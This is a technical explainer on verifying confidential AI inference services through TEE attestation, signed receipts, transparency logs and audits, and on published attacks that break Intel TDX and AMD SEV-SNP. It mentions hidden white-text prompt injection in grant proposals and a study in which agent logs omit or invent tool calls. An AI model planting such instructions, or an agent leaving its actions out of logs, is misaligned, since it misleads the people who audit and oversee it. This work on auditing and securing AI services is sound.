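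These proofs don't rule out a second tree. An operator could show the lawyer's device a tree with an extra release and show everyone else a tree without it, each with a valid signature. People can discover this only by comparing signed roots, so a log needs independent observers who collect roots from different places.

Apple's devices check Private Cloud Compute nodes against a log of this kind. When Apple introduced the service in 2024, it promised to log the measurements of every production release and to publish the software images within 90 days. It also released tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download a release and run the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac.

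To run a special version that copied prompts, Apple would therefore have to log it, show some devices a different log, or change the check on the devices. A logged release leaves lasting evidence, but it can process requests for weeks before anybody outside Apple can inspect it.

Apple publishes the source code of only some components, so outsiders can't rebuild the images and have to analyse compiled programs. Published source code is weaker evidence without a reproducible build. With a complete reproducible build, Dittmar and colleagues could have determined whether the running image included the token check that Apple's servers appeared to skip.

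### How the model weights enter the chain

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and operators may replace them more often than the program that runs the model. If the measurement covers only the program, an operator can swap in a cheaper model without changing the measurement.

One remedy is to put the weights on a read-only disk and include the disk's root hash in the measured start-up options. Changing a single weight then changes the launch measurement, but every new model needs a new reference value for the whole VM.

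Developers can instead keep the weights W outside the image and write their expected hash h into the measured program. The program reads the weights file and stops unless H(W) = h. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at 2 gigabytes per second delays the start by 70 seconds. The program must also use the same bytes it checked.

The third method leaves the choice of model open until the program is running. The measured program hashes the weights it has loaded and puts the result into the report data beside the key. With the label L, key K and nonce N from before, the digest becomes

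D = SHA-512(len(L) ‖ L ‖ len(K) ‖ K ‖ len(N) ‖ N ‖ H(W))

The server sends H(W) along with the quote, and the client recomputes D. One approved program can then run many models, and the client learns which model it is using. The client relies on the program to hash the weights it actually uses and to close old connections when it loads different weights.

A hash of weights is useful only if the client knows which model it stands for. Anyone can download an open-weight model and hash it, but operators often convert models to a smaller number format before running them. The converted file has a different hash, so an auditor has to repeat the conversion exactly to reproduce it.

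With a closed model, the hash serves as a commitment. The lawyer can check that today's model is the same as yesterday's, or the same as one an outside evaluator tested, without learning anything about the weights.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives to a model, also affects the answers. Operators can commit to it in the same way, but a short text is easier to guess than a set of weights, and anyone can check a guess by hashing it and comparing the result. An operator who wants to keep the prompt secret therefore has to add a random value before hashing it. Meta logs its prompts as well. The scope of a second audit of Private Processing, by NCC Group (2025), includes transparency proofs for both TEE images and prompts.

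### One digest for a key and a private model

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service that joins a TLS key to an approved model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to specialise a model. The trainer leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns two thin matrices A and B, which together form an adapter:

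W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

A has r rows, B has r columns, and α sets the strength of the change. For a square matrix with 1,024 rows and r = 16, the adapter has about 3% as many numbers as the original.

The service has three parties. A cloud operator supplies the TDX machine, a model owner supplies a private adapter for a public base model, and a client supplies prompts. The owner doesn't want the others to see the adapter, and the client doesn't want the others to see the prompts. Each of them opens a separate TLS connection to the same VM and checks it independently. For each check, the VM puts one 64-byte SHA-512 digest of seven items into the report data:

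| Item in the digest | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Protocol identifier | Separates this use of the report data from others |
| Nonce of 32 bytes | Shows that the quote is fresh |
| TLS public key | Ties the quote to the server's key |
| Session identifier of 32 bytes | Distinguishes one connection from another |
| Role, either client or owner | Keeps one party's messages from passing as the other's |
| Workload identity | Names the approved service definition |
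| Hash of the boot log | Ties the log to this quote |

None of the seven items is a hash of the weights, so the digest is linked to the weights only indirectly. The workload identity is only a name set by the software, and a modified program could use the same one. The verifier uses this name to look up an approved definition, then replays the boot log and compares the result with both the registers in the quote and the approved values. The measurements cover the kernel, the start-up options and a read-only file system that contains the program and the files it needs.

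The measured program then checks the base model, the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) and their settings against a list of approved hashes. The adapter arrives encrypted, and the owner releases the decryption key only after the quote passes verification. The program then decrypts the adapter inside the VM, checks its identity and confirms that its 392 matrices have the expected shapes.

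Li and colleagues tested these links on real TDX hardware with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and an adapter that extracts hotel and restaurant bookings from conversations:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Start the approved image three times | Both parties accepted it each time |
| Change the program but keep its name | Rejected before either party sent a secret |
| Change the start-up options | Rejected before either party sent a secret |
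| Check two existing quotes against 18 altered sets of binding data | All 18 rejected |
| Replace the base weights before the hash check | All 24 processes refused to load them |
| Replace them after the check, with a program that reopens the file | All 180 outputs changed |
| Replace them after the check, with a program that keeps the checked bytes | All 180 outputs stayed the same |
| Switch the adapter off | All 144 outputs changed |

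The two results for replacement after the check show why a correct hash may not be enough. Both programs hashed the right file, but one then reopened it by name, and by then the name led to different weights. On a read-only image both programs were safe, because nobody could replace the file after the check.

On this setup, calls that went through the protected service and its checks took about 0.9% longer than direct calls to the model. Both kinds of call ran inside the same TDX machine, so the figure doesn't include any slowdown from TDX itself.

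The platform reported an outdated security version, so a strict client would have refused the machine, but the researchers set their verifier to accept it. They also tested only two tampered images, and the whole model ran on the CPU.

The protection against relays depends on the session identifier, which Li and colleagues describe only as a 32-byte value. An attacker with a copy of the TLS private key could still relay a fresh quote unless the software derives the identifier from the TLS handshake.

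### The graphics processor signs its own report

Commercial models are usually too large to run quickly on a CPU, so most services use graphics processors (GPUs). The quote that contains the key comes from the CPU, and its measurement doesn't cover the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the GPU keeps the host out of its memory and signs a report of its own. Software in the confidential VM has to connect the two:

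1. The GPU driver in the VM agrees on encryption keys with the GPU, which proves its identity with a key that NVIDIA has certified.
2. Software in the VM sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report on its firmware and settings.
3. The software checks the signature, the certificates and the nonce, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
4. If everything matches, it lets the model server use the GPU.
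5. The driver encrypts the data that it sends to the GPU, and the GPU encrypts the results.

The lawyer's client then doesn't need to see the GPU's report. It checks the CPU's quote, and whoever approved the reference value has confirmed that the measured software refuses any GPU that fails these steps.

A service could also send both reports to the client and leave the checking to her. Suppose her client sends one nonce and gets back a CPU quote and a GPU report, both genuine and containing that nonce. But the operator has connected the VM to an ordinary GPU whose memory he can read, and he got the GPU report by forwarding the nonce to a protected GPU in another server. If the approved software in the VM doesn't check the GPU, both reports pass and the contract ends up in the ordinary GPU's memory, where the operator can read it. As with the proxy, the client has no evidence that the two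 reports concern the same system.

The software could add a hash of the GPU's report to the report data, beside the key. The hash helps only if the software got that report from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted link. If the software accepts any report the operator supplies, the hash can link the quote to the wrong GPU. So even a customer whose client checks both processors, as Cohere's proxy does on AMD machines, still needs to know what the software in the VM does.

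The GPU's location matters less than who holds the encryption keys. A protected GPU in the next rack would keep the contract just as confidential if only that GPU and the VM had the keys to the link between them.

Large models often run on several GPUs. The software then has to check each GPU and determine whether the hardware protects the data the GPUs exchange directly.

### Inputs that nobody measured

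Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing in 2025, before Meta launched it. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues: 8 high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Meta fully fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed 4. It left the other 8 unfixed, all low severity or informational, and gave a reason for each.

Two of the findings concern data that entered the VM without affecting the measurement. The first was a set of configuration files that the VM loaded after the platform had taken the measurement. They contained environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load the library it names into a program. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server, even though Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*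 (2025) promises that not even Meta can read the messages. The phone's check of the quote would still have succeeded.

The other input was the ACPI tables, which the host provides to describe the available hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have listed fake devices with access to arbitrary memory. The VM's operating system would have granted that access when it processed the tables at start-up, and the hypervisor could then have extracted messages or encryption keys. An attacker could exploit either flaw even if the VM had generated its own TLS key and put the correct hash in the quote.

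Meta still doesn't measure the environment variables, but its software now accepts only letters, digits and a few symbols in them and rejects dangerous names such as LD_PRELOAD. Meta also wrote its own bootloader, which verifies the ACPI tables' signatures, so tampering with the tables now changes the measurement. Trail of Bits recommends that every input be either measured or handled as if an attacker had written it.

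Another finding was that Meta's client read the firmware version from the attestation report, where an attacker who had compromised old firmware could fake a newer version. The client now reads the version from the AMD-signed certificate for the chip's signing key.

The auditors also found that the report contained nothing from the client. An attacker who had once extracted a VM's TLS keys could have replayed its report indefinitely from any server. Meta added the random value from the client's opening TLS message to the report, so an old report no longer works. This doesn't rule out the relay attack that Sardar and colleagues still consider possible. Trail of Bits advises using a value derived from the handshake messages instead.

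### Policies that allow too much

Some services measure a general-purpose VM and decide later which containers to run in it. Kata Containers, an open-source project, supplies a small agent program for such VMs. The host tells the agent which containers to start, and the agent compares each request with a policy that lists the permitted container images, commands and disk mounts. The platform includes a hash of the policy in the quote, so the client can tell which policy applies. The client also needs to know that the policy excludes everything harmful.

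Edgeless Systems' product Contrast generates these policies automatically. The company's critical advisory of 24 August is titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions". According to Sardar and colleagues, Markus Rudy found the flaw, and Songbo Bu and Sardar found it independently.

Suppose the policy for the lawyer's service fails to block a container substitution. The host starts a container the developer did not approve, and the quote still contains the expected measurement and policy hash. If the substituted program generates the TLS key and requests the quote, the key is correctly bound to the VM, and the client encrypts the contract to the unapproved program.

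Other flaws in generated policies let the host tamper with files inside the VM. OSV's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026) describes one in Contrast from April, rated 8.1. A faulty check on copied files let a malicious process on the host write anywhere in the VM's root file system. A notice of 20 August on the security site Openwall (2026) describes another in Kata's own policy generator, whose rules for mounting storage were too loose. A malicious host operator could place content of their choice over sensitive locations, which might expose confidential data.

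A verifier that compares only hashes can't detect a permissive policy. Trustee currently reports only a policy's digest. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues wrote a component that reads the policy and reports the permitted images, commands and debugging settings, so a client can set rules for each. The component would reveal a policy that openly permits a login shell, but it might not reveal a subtle gap in how the agent applies a rule.

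Their design also measures the verification code. The server supplies or names a small verification program, which the verifier runs in isolation. The result includes the program's hash, so the client can decide whether to trust the program. For SEV-SNP quotes, this design added less than 3 milliseconds when the verifier's own software did the cryptography outside the isolated program.

### What approved software may still do

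An attacker can exploit a bug in an approved program without changing its launch measurement. The verifier can stop accepting that version once somebody finds the bug, but this doesn't protect prompts the attacker has already copied.

The approved program may also record prompts on purpose, perhaps to detect abuse or investigate errors, and only someone who reads the code will notice. Prompts can also leak on the client's side. A low-severity finding in the Trail of Bits audit was that the client could log sensitive data related to the model's work.

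The launch measurement also doesn't cover later changes, such as an administrator logging in and installing software. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by building restrictions into the measured image. It has no interactive console or cloud management agent, it limits the loading of kernel modules, and the model server runs without administrator rights. The program also blocks any replacement of the adapter once it has loaded one.

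None of these precautions determines how well the model works. A hash identifies the weights but doesn't show whether they produce careful summaries or contain a hidden flaw from training. The same adapter can also give different answers on different machines. Li and colleagues ran their adapter with a 16-bit version of the base model on a GPU and with a 4-bit version in the TDX machine. The two produced identical text for only 310 of 400 conversations. The service in the TDX machine got all the booking details right in 240 of them.

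## Can someone outside the connection check what the service did?

Suppose the lawyer's summary is missing a penalty clause, and the company that hired her sues. She says the AI service omitted the clause, but the service's operator says she deleted it. An auditor has to work out what happened from records. The lawyer's software was part of the connection, so it could choose a nonce, check the quote and compute the session keys. The auditor can't do any of this afterwards. A regulator, or a second company that relies on the summary, is in the same position.

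### Why a recorded TLS session convinces only the client

After the handshake, TLS encrypts every message and protects it with a checksum that only someone with the session keys can compute. Each direction has its own key, but both ends know both keys. When a summary arrives with a valid checksum, the lawyer's software can attribute it to the server because the software didn't write it itself. The auditor can't rule out that the lawyer wrote a different summary, encrypted it with the server's sending key and inserted it into the recording. *DECO* (2019), a design for proving facts about web data to others, rejects plain recordings for this reason. The operator could forge a recording in the same way. *PDFS* (2018) notes that TLS was never designed for non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops a sender from later denying a message.

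The recording contains a signature, the server's CertificateVerify, but the server makes it before receiving the contract, so it covers only the handshake. Tying the quote to the session shows the auditor that a TEE took part in it, but either end could still have invented the messages that followed.

One remedy requires no change to the server. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes how a client can operate its end of a TLS connection jointly with a notary. They use multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. The notary can sign the session's data without seeing the plaintext, and the client can later reveal selected parts to an auditor. The auditor has to trust the notary not to collude with the client. The notary's signature shows what the server sent, but not which software produced it.

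### A second attested key for signatures

A service with a TEE can sign its answers itself. The software in the TEE generates a second key pair, with private key u and public key U, and uses it only for signatures. It includes U in the report data together with the encryption key K:

D = SHA-512(len(L) ‖ L ‖ len(K) ‖ K ‖ len(U) ‖ U ‖ len(N) ‖ N)

After each response, or at the end of a session, the software signs a receipt with u. The auditor checks the quote, confirms that it covers U, and uses U to check the receipt. The lawyer doesn't have u, so she can't create a receipt for a summary that the service never wrote.

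A company can also sign answers without a TEE. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding such signatures to existing language-model services. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer made the claim. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that such a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. If a quote covers U, however, the signature comes from the measured program, and the operator can't make one on an ordinary server unless u has leaked.

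The signature protects only what the receipt contains. Each field prevents a particular substitution or replay:

| Field | What somebody could do without it |
|---|---|
| Record type and version | Present another signature made with u as a receipt |
| Hash of the request | Pair the summary with a different contract |
| Hash and length of the response, and an end marker | Alter the summary or cut it short |
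| Model identifier, ideally a hash of the weights | Attribute the summary to a different model |
| Session and request identifiers | Use one receipt for two identical requests |
| Counter or time | Present an old receipt as a recent one |
| Hash of the quote | Pair the receipt with an earlier quote for U, from before the VM loaded further software |

The auditor arrives too late to send a nonce, so evidence of the receipt's age has to come from someone other than the operator. A timestamping authority can sign the receipt's hash together with the current time, which shows that the receipt existed by then. Someone who steals u next year can't get a timestamp from this year. To let the auditor repeat the checks, the service or the client also has to keep the quote, the certificates and the firmware lists from that time.

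Chatbots send their answers in pieces, which somebody could drop or reorder. Guan links the pieces in a hash chain. Leaving out the purpose labels, and with r for the hash of the request and mᵢ for the i-th piece:

c₀ = H(r) and cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ mᵢ))

The service signs the last value, cₙ. Changing, removing or moving any piece changes cₙ, and so does using a different request. The service can also sign intermediate values, so a client whose connection breaks can still prove what it received.

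A hashed request can be guessed in the same way as a hashed system prompt. If the contract is a standard form in which only the price varies, whoever stores the receipts could try one price after another until the hash matches. So here too, the software has to add a random value before hashing, and the lawyer reveals that value only to the auditor.

#### Why not sign with the encryption key?

Decryption keys and signing keys need different lifetimes. The TEE should erase decryption keys quickly to protect recorded requests, but a signing key is more useful to an auditor if it lasts for a whole reporting period, because its receipts then form one numbered series.

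The signing and decryption keys also differ in who may hold them. If Cohere's replicas also signed with the decryption key they share, an auditor couldn't tell which machine had signed, and anyone who stole the key from one replica could forge receipts for all of them. An investigator might lawfully receive a decryption key to read stored requests, and that shouldn't also let them write receipts. With separate keys, someone who steals only the signing key u can forge receipts but can't read the contract.

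### A gateway that signs the path of each request

In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) built a gateway that uses both kinds of key. Like the AEGIS router, it forwards requests to other companies' models and handles the prompts inside a TEE. AEGIS is mainly meant to protect the traffic, but this gateway also has to account for where it sent each request and what that cost.

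The client sends routing rules with its request. They list the providers to try first, the providers to use after particular failures, the maximum number of attempts and the hash of a price list. The operator signs its own rules, and the program in the TEE follows only routes that both sets allow. Suppose the lawyer's firm requires provider A and allows provider B only if A times out. A gateway that goes straight to B uses an allowed provider but still breaks the rules. The receipt therefore has to list every attempt, including those that failed.

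A request proceeds as follows:

1. The client sends a nonce and receives a quote that covers the nonce, a channel key and a separate signing key.
2. It checks the quote, sets up an encrypted channel with the channel key, and sends the prompt and its rules.
3. The program contacts the provider over TLS and passes the answer back piece by piece.
4. When the answer is complete, the program signs a closing record. This contains hashes of the request, the rules and the price list, every attempt with its outcome, the provider's token counts, the charge, and the length and hash of the answer.
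5. The client recomputes the hashes and the charge from its own copies and checks the attempts against the rules. It then marks the request as finished, so that nobody can use the same record to confirm it twice.

The charge depends on the numbers of input tokens nᵢ, cached input tokens n_c and output tokens nₒ, with prices λ per million tokens:

charge = (λᵢ(nᵢ − n_c) + λ_c n_c + λₒ nₒ) / 1,000,000

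A request with 10,000 input tokens, 4,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens would cost $0.018 at hypothetical prices per million tokens of $2 for uncached input, $0.50 for cached input and $8 for output. The record shows that the gateway applied the agreed prices to the token counts it received, but the provider could have inflated those counts.

Wang and Tian ran 41 test scenarios. Their software accepted the valid records and the permitted fallbacks. It rejected swapped records, missing or reordered pieces, wrong keys, an outdated nonce and a record from which they had removed a failed first attempt.

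The researchers measured speed on a single computer without a TEE. With one request at a time, protection added 0.44 milliseconds at the 95th percentile compared with an unprotected gateway. Peak throughput fell from 13,500 to 10,650 requests a second. Closing records were about 1.7 kilobytes. They also sent 30 live requests through a version in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. Each request had only one permitted route, so this didn't test fallback. The requests typically took more than three seconds, so a client wouldn't notice a delay of half a millisecond.

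The security proof concerns a client that kept its own copy of the request and checks the result itself. An auditor who also distrusts the client can verify less, because the client doesn't sign anything in the record. The record shows that the gateway received a certain request, but not that the lawyer sent it. To prove that, she would have to sign the request with her own key.

### From loaded software to a computed answer

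Even when the gateway works correctly, its signature on an answer doesn't show how the provider produced it. Wang and Tian say that the model name in a request doesn't establish which model the provider ran. If the model runs in the TEE, the auditor can learn more, but a quote alone still isn't enough to check what the service did.

Remote attestation shows which software is installed on a device, but not what the device computes afterwards. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) explains this gap for small devices such as smart cameras. A proof of execution covers the computation too. The verifier sends a challenge and names a function F, and the device runs F on an input x. A small trusted component monitors the run and aborts it if anything interferes. This component produces evidence only after F has finished, and the evidence covers the challenge, F, x and the output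 y. The proof has to rule out outputs that were never computed, or that came from another device, another model, different code or an unfinished run.

In a typical confidential VM, no separate component monitors the model server. The auditor can reach a similar conclusion by combining three pieces of evidence:

1. The quote shows that the platform loaded program P and, if P is the program that filled the report data, that U belongs to P.
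2. The receipt shows that the holder of u signed the pair (x, y).
3. P's source code shows that P keeps u secret and signs (x, y) only after computing y from x with the stated weights.

The signature connects the program to this particular answer. Without it, the auditor would have a quote and a summary, and anyone could have written the summary. The source code matters just as much, because if P signs any pair that another program submits, the operator can have a cheaper model write the summary and still get a valid receipt. An attacker who takes over P after launch can also make it sign anything.

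In a conversation, an answer also depends on what came before. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that signs hashes of the program's state before and after each call, along with the input, the output, the measurement and a hash of the quote. The auditor checks that each call starts from the state in which the previous one ended. The design also needs rollback protection, or the operator could restore an old state and continue the conversation differently.

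Cryptographers are working on proofs that don't depend on trusted hardware or on the program's own signature. The provider commits to its weights and then proves that an answer is consistent with them, without revealing the weights. These proofs still take a lot of computation. Song reports that FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system he knows of, needs about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as a server with eight GPUs needs to process the prompt. His own system checks only random samples of the computation, yet a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds of GPU time. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. A receipt from a TEE takes a fraction of a millisecond to sign and covers the whole answer, but the auditor has to trust the hardware and the program.

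### An audit of grant evaluations

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies receipts to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model instead of focusing on scientific merit. A rejected applicant may still want proof that the agency used the approved rubric and didn't change the score afterwards.

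In his design, software outside the TEE first converts the proposal to plain text and removes hidden instructions, such as white text telling the model to give full marks. The model then scores the text inside the TEE. For each proposal, the TEE signs a bundle with:

- hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full model input and the output
- the output itself
- the measurement, which covers the model, the rubric and the prompt template
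- the attestation report
- a timestamp from an outside authority

Each session uses a new signing key, and the agency puts the bundles in an append-only log. An auditor who hasn't seen the rubric can still check the attestation report, compare the measurement with a public list of approved hashes, hash the output and the original file, and check that the timestamp predates the dispute.

Bicakci says the attestation report certifies the signing key, but his formula for the report contains only the measurement, a nonce and a time. An implementation has to add the key's hash to the report. Otherwise, the agency could sign altered scores with its own key and attach a genuine report.

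The cleaning step is another weak point because it happens outside the TEE. The bundle contains hashes of the original file and the cleaned text, but the signature doesn't prove that the cleaned text came from that file. An agency could delete a strong paragraph and have the model score the rest. To detect this, the auditor has to repeat the cleaning with the same rules and compare the hashes. Running the cleaning software inside the TEE would make this check unnecessary, but there would be more code to inspect.

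Bicakci proposes the design without measurements and limits the claims about it accordingly. The bundle can show that the approved model scored a certain text, but not that the model or the rubric is fair. A human panel makes the final decision.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. The agency could score a proposal five times, keep the result it prefers and delete the other four bundles before they reach the log. The remaining bundle would pass every check.

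### Requests without receipts

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes the integrity of records from their completeness. Signatures and hash chains can show that nobody has changed a record, but not that every event was recorded. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Zhao points out that the act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

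Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied the logs of AI agents. The program that runs an agent's tools usually also writes the log. In 28 runs, the researchers made such a program omit or invent entries in a hash-chained log, and the chain passed verification every time. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it.

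Attestation would expose a program modified to falsify its logs, because its measurement would differ. But an approved program can also omit events from its logs. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects model replies that contain several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the logs in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program with one company's model. If SWE-agent had run in a TEE and signed those logs, the signatures would still have been valid.

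A counter in the receipts lets an auditor detect some missing receipts. An auditor who has receipts 1 to 216 and 218 to 500 knows that 217 is missing, but can't tell whether 501 exists. If the operator restarts the service with a new signing key, a new series begins. The auditor therefore needs a list of all signing keys and the last number for each, and a dishonest operator could leave a key off the list.

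A second record kept by someone else is stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues kept an independent log of the traffic between the agent program and the model. They compared the two logs and found 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. For the lawyer's service, an outside relay could count encrypted requests without reading them, and the auditor could compare that count with the number of receipts.

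In Du and colleagues' design, a broker that forwards a request to a provider signs a record of the handover, and the provider countersigns it. Each company keeps a copy that it can later give to an auditor, who requires exactly one receipt for every handover. These records let the auditor catch a broker that forwards two requests, then bills the first one twice and leaves out the second. Checking the receipts one at a time would miss this because each receipt is genuine. If both companies hide a request, the auditor has no evidence that it existed.

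Receipts also don't cover work on other machines. An operator could run the attested service for clients that demand quotes and send everyone else to an ordinary server, perhaps with the same model. The auditor would see a perfect series of receipts from the attested service and none from the other server. To establish that the attested service handled all traffic, the auditor needs an independent record from a point that every request must pass through. Under Zhao's rules, a single authenticated request handled elsewhere would contradict the operator's claim. If the auditor has neither such a request nor an independent record, the claim remains undecided.

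## What remains if the hardware's protection is broken?

Every check so far relies on the platform to keep its attestation key secret and to keep the operator out of the TEE. Since 2025, researchers have defeated both protections on current server processors. The conclusions a client can still draw depend on whether the attacker got the TEE's channel key (the private half of the attested key), the platform's attestation key, or access to a running TEE.

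An attacker with the channel key can impersonate one service, for instance by relaying the real server's quote. The quote still correctly describes software running on a real machine, so the client's only false belief is that nobody else has the key.

An attacker who has the attestation key can forge a quote. He generates a key pair on an ordinary computer, computes the digest over his public key and the lawyer's nonce, adds the approved measurement and signs the quote. Tying the quote to the session doesn't stop him, because he can put the value for his own session with the lawyer into the report data. He can also certify his own signing key and issue receipts for answers that no model generated. If the service's nodes share a decryption key, he can get a copy from the key service by posing as a new node, then read requests meant for any of them.

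If isolation fails, the attacker can read the contract from the genuine server's memory without impersonating anyone, and can usually take the channel key too. An attacker who can also write to memory can change the program after launch, so the measurement no longer matches the software that is running. The table shows how the three losses affect the five findings that support the client's conclusion.

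| Finding | Channel key leaked | Attestation key leaked | Isolation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine platform signed the quote | Holds | Fails | Holds, unless the attestation key was in the exposed memory |
| Software with this measurement chose the report data | Holds | Fails | Fails if the attacker can change the software or its recorded measurement |
| The report data stands for this key, purpose and nonce | Holds | Holds | Holds |
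| The private key exists only inside the TEE | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The peer holds the private key | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The client establishes the third and fifth findings by its own calculation, so they still hold after all three losses. They link the connection to a key but don't show where that key is.

For a remote verifier, a stolen attestation key is the worst of these losses. A leaked channel key normally endangers one service, and a broken TEE endangers the people whose data reaches it. An attacker with the attestation key can forge a quote containing any measurement and any public key, and so deceive clients of services whose own machines are intact. But the attestation key doesn't decrypt anything by itself.

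### Attacks with access to the machine

Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. One of them, WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the encrypted traffic to memory. Another, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also interferes with that traffic. Intel confirmed that attackers could use either method to obtain SGX attestation keys.

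Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven said Battering RAM's hardware cost less than 50 euros. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reported that Battering RAM let attackers read and write SGX enclave memory and produce false attestation for SEV-SNP machines.

The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended their work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 generation. They built their set-up for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had estimated a cost of about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to a press account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

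On Intel, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign SGX or TDX quotes for software running outside any TEE. The machine they took the key from had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so even a client that required current firmware would have accepted the forged quotes.

Two other experiments show that protecting only the attestation key would not be enough. Secret, a blockchain network, shares one master key among all its validators. The researchers extracted a single node's Diffie-Hellman key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without forging a quote. On the AMD machine, they extracted a signing key from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM. AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, doesn't protect against someone connected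 to the memory hardware.

TEE.fail also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, without stealing a GPU's key. The attack combined a forged TDX quote with a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The GPU's evidence was correct, but the client relies on measured software in the confidential VM to check that the evidence comes from the GPU in use. If the CPU quote is forged, that software may not be running.

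DDRop, an attack from researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack uses a device that costs under $200 and works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. On an up-to-date TDX system, the researchers read another VM's memory and switched that VM into debug mode. They also overwrote a launch measurement, which would let a VM under the attacker's control pass as a trusted one. They demonstrated the memory reading and the debug switch only in TDX's default integrity mode.

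Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the protection they promise. Intel declined to issue a CVE number for WireTap or Battering RAM, citing limits it had stated in 2021. It recommended a cryptographic integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position on the DDR5 attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations either. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave the same answer to a related attack by some of the Battering RAM researchers.

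### Attacks by the host's software

An operator who attacks through software is the adversary that SEV-SNP is supposed to resist, and several attacks published in 2026 succeeded from that position:

| Attack | Tested processors | What the attacker controls | What the researchers obtained | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | AMD EPYC | The host's software | Read and write access to a VM's memory, and false attestation reports | Fix available |
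| Staleus | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5) | Hypervisor | Read and write access to the memory of a fully attested VM | Accepted as in scope, with a CVE number and an advisory |
| Mior | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Read and write access to a VM's memory, and false attestation reports | Firmware dated 12 August, with platform firmware planned for December |
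| Skyfall | AMD EPYC | Hypervisor | Saved processor registers and a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated 12 August, with platform firmware planned for November |

Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the Fabricked attack in April, and Tom's Hardware reported that it succeeded every time. Another ETH Zurich attack, *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), also succeeded every time on two generations of processors, and could bias the Linux kernel's random number generator inside the VM. An attacker who did this before the server generated its TLS key might be able to guess the key without reading it from memory. According to the researchers' own summary (XCA, *Staleus*, 2026), the attack requires neither physical access nor any particular program in the victim's VM.

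The Mior and Skyfall attacks became public in November. In Mior's tests, the researchers gained access to a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only. It does require a device the attacker controls, but an AI server normally contains graphics cards anyway. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software could also recover AMD's decrypted microcode.

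Mior also shows that an attacker can get a false quote without stealing the attestation key. The researchers gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's Secure Processor then used its genuine key to sign reports that described the harmless software. This attack would deceive the lawyer's client as badly as a stolen key would, but the attacker needs a vulnerable machine each time he wants a new false report.

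### Updates, revocation and short-lived keys

Updates work best against flaws like the ones in this table. Once a corrected version is available, clients can raise their minimum firmware version. This takes time. AMD's firmware for Mior was dated August, but in mid-November AMD still planned to send server makers the platform firmware in December.

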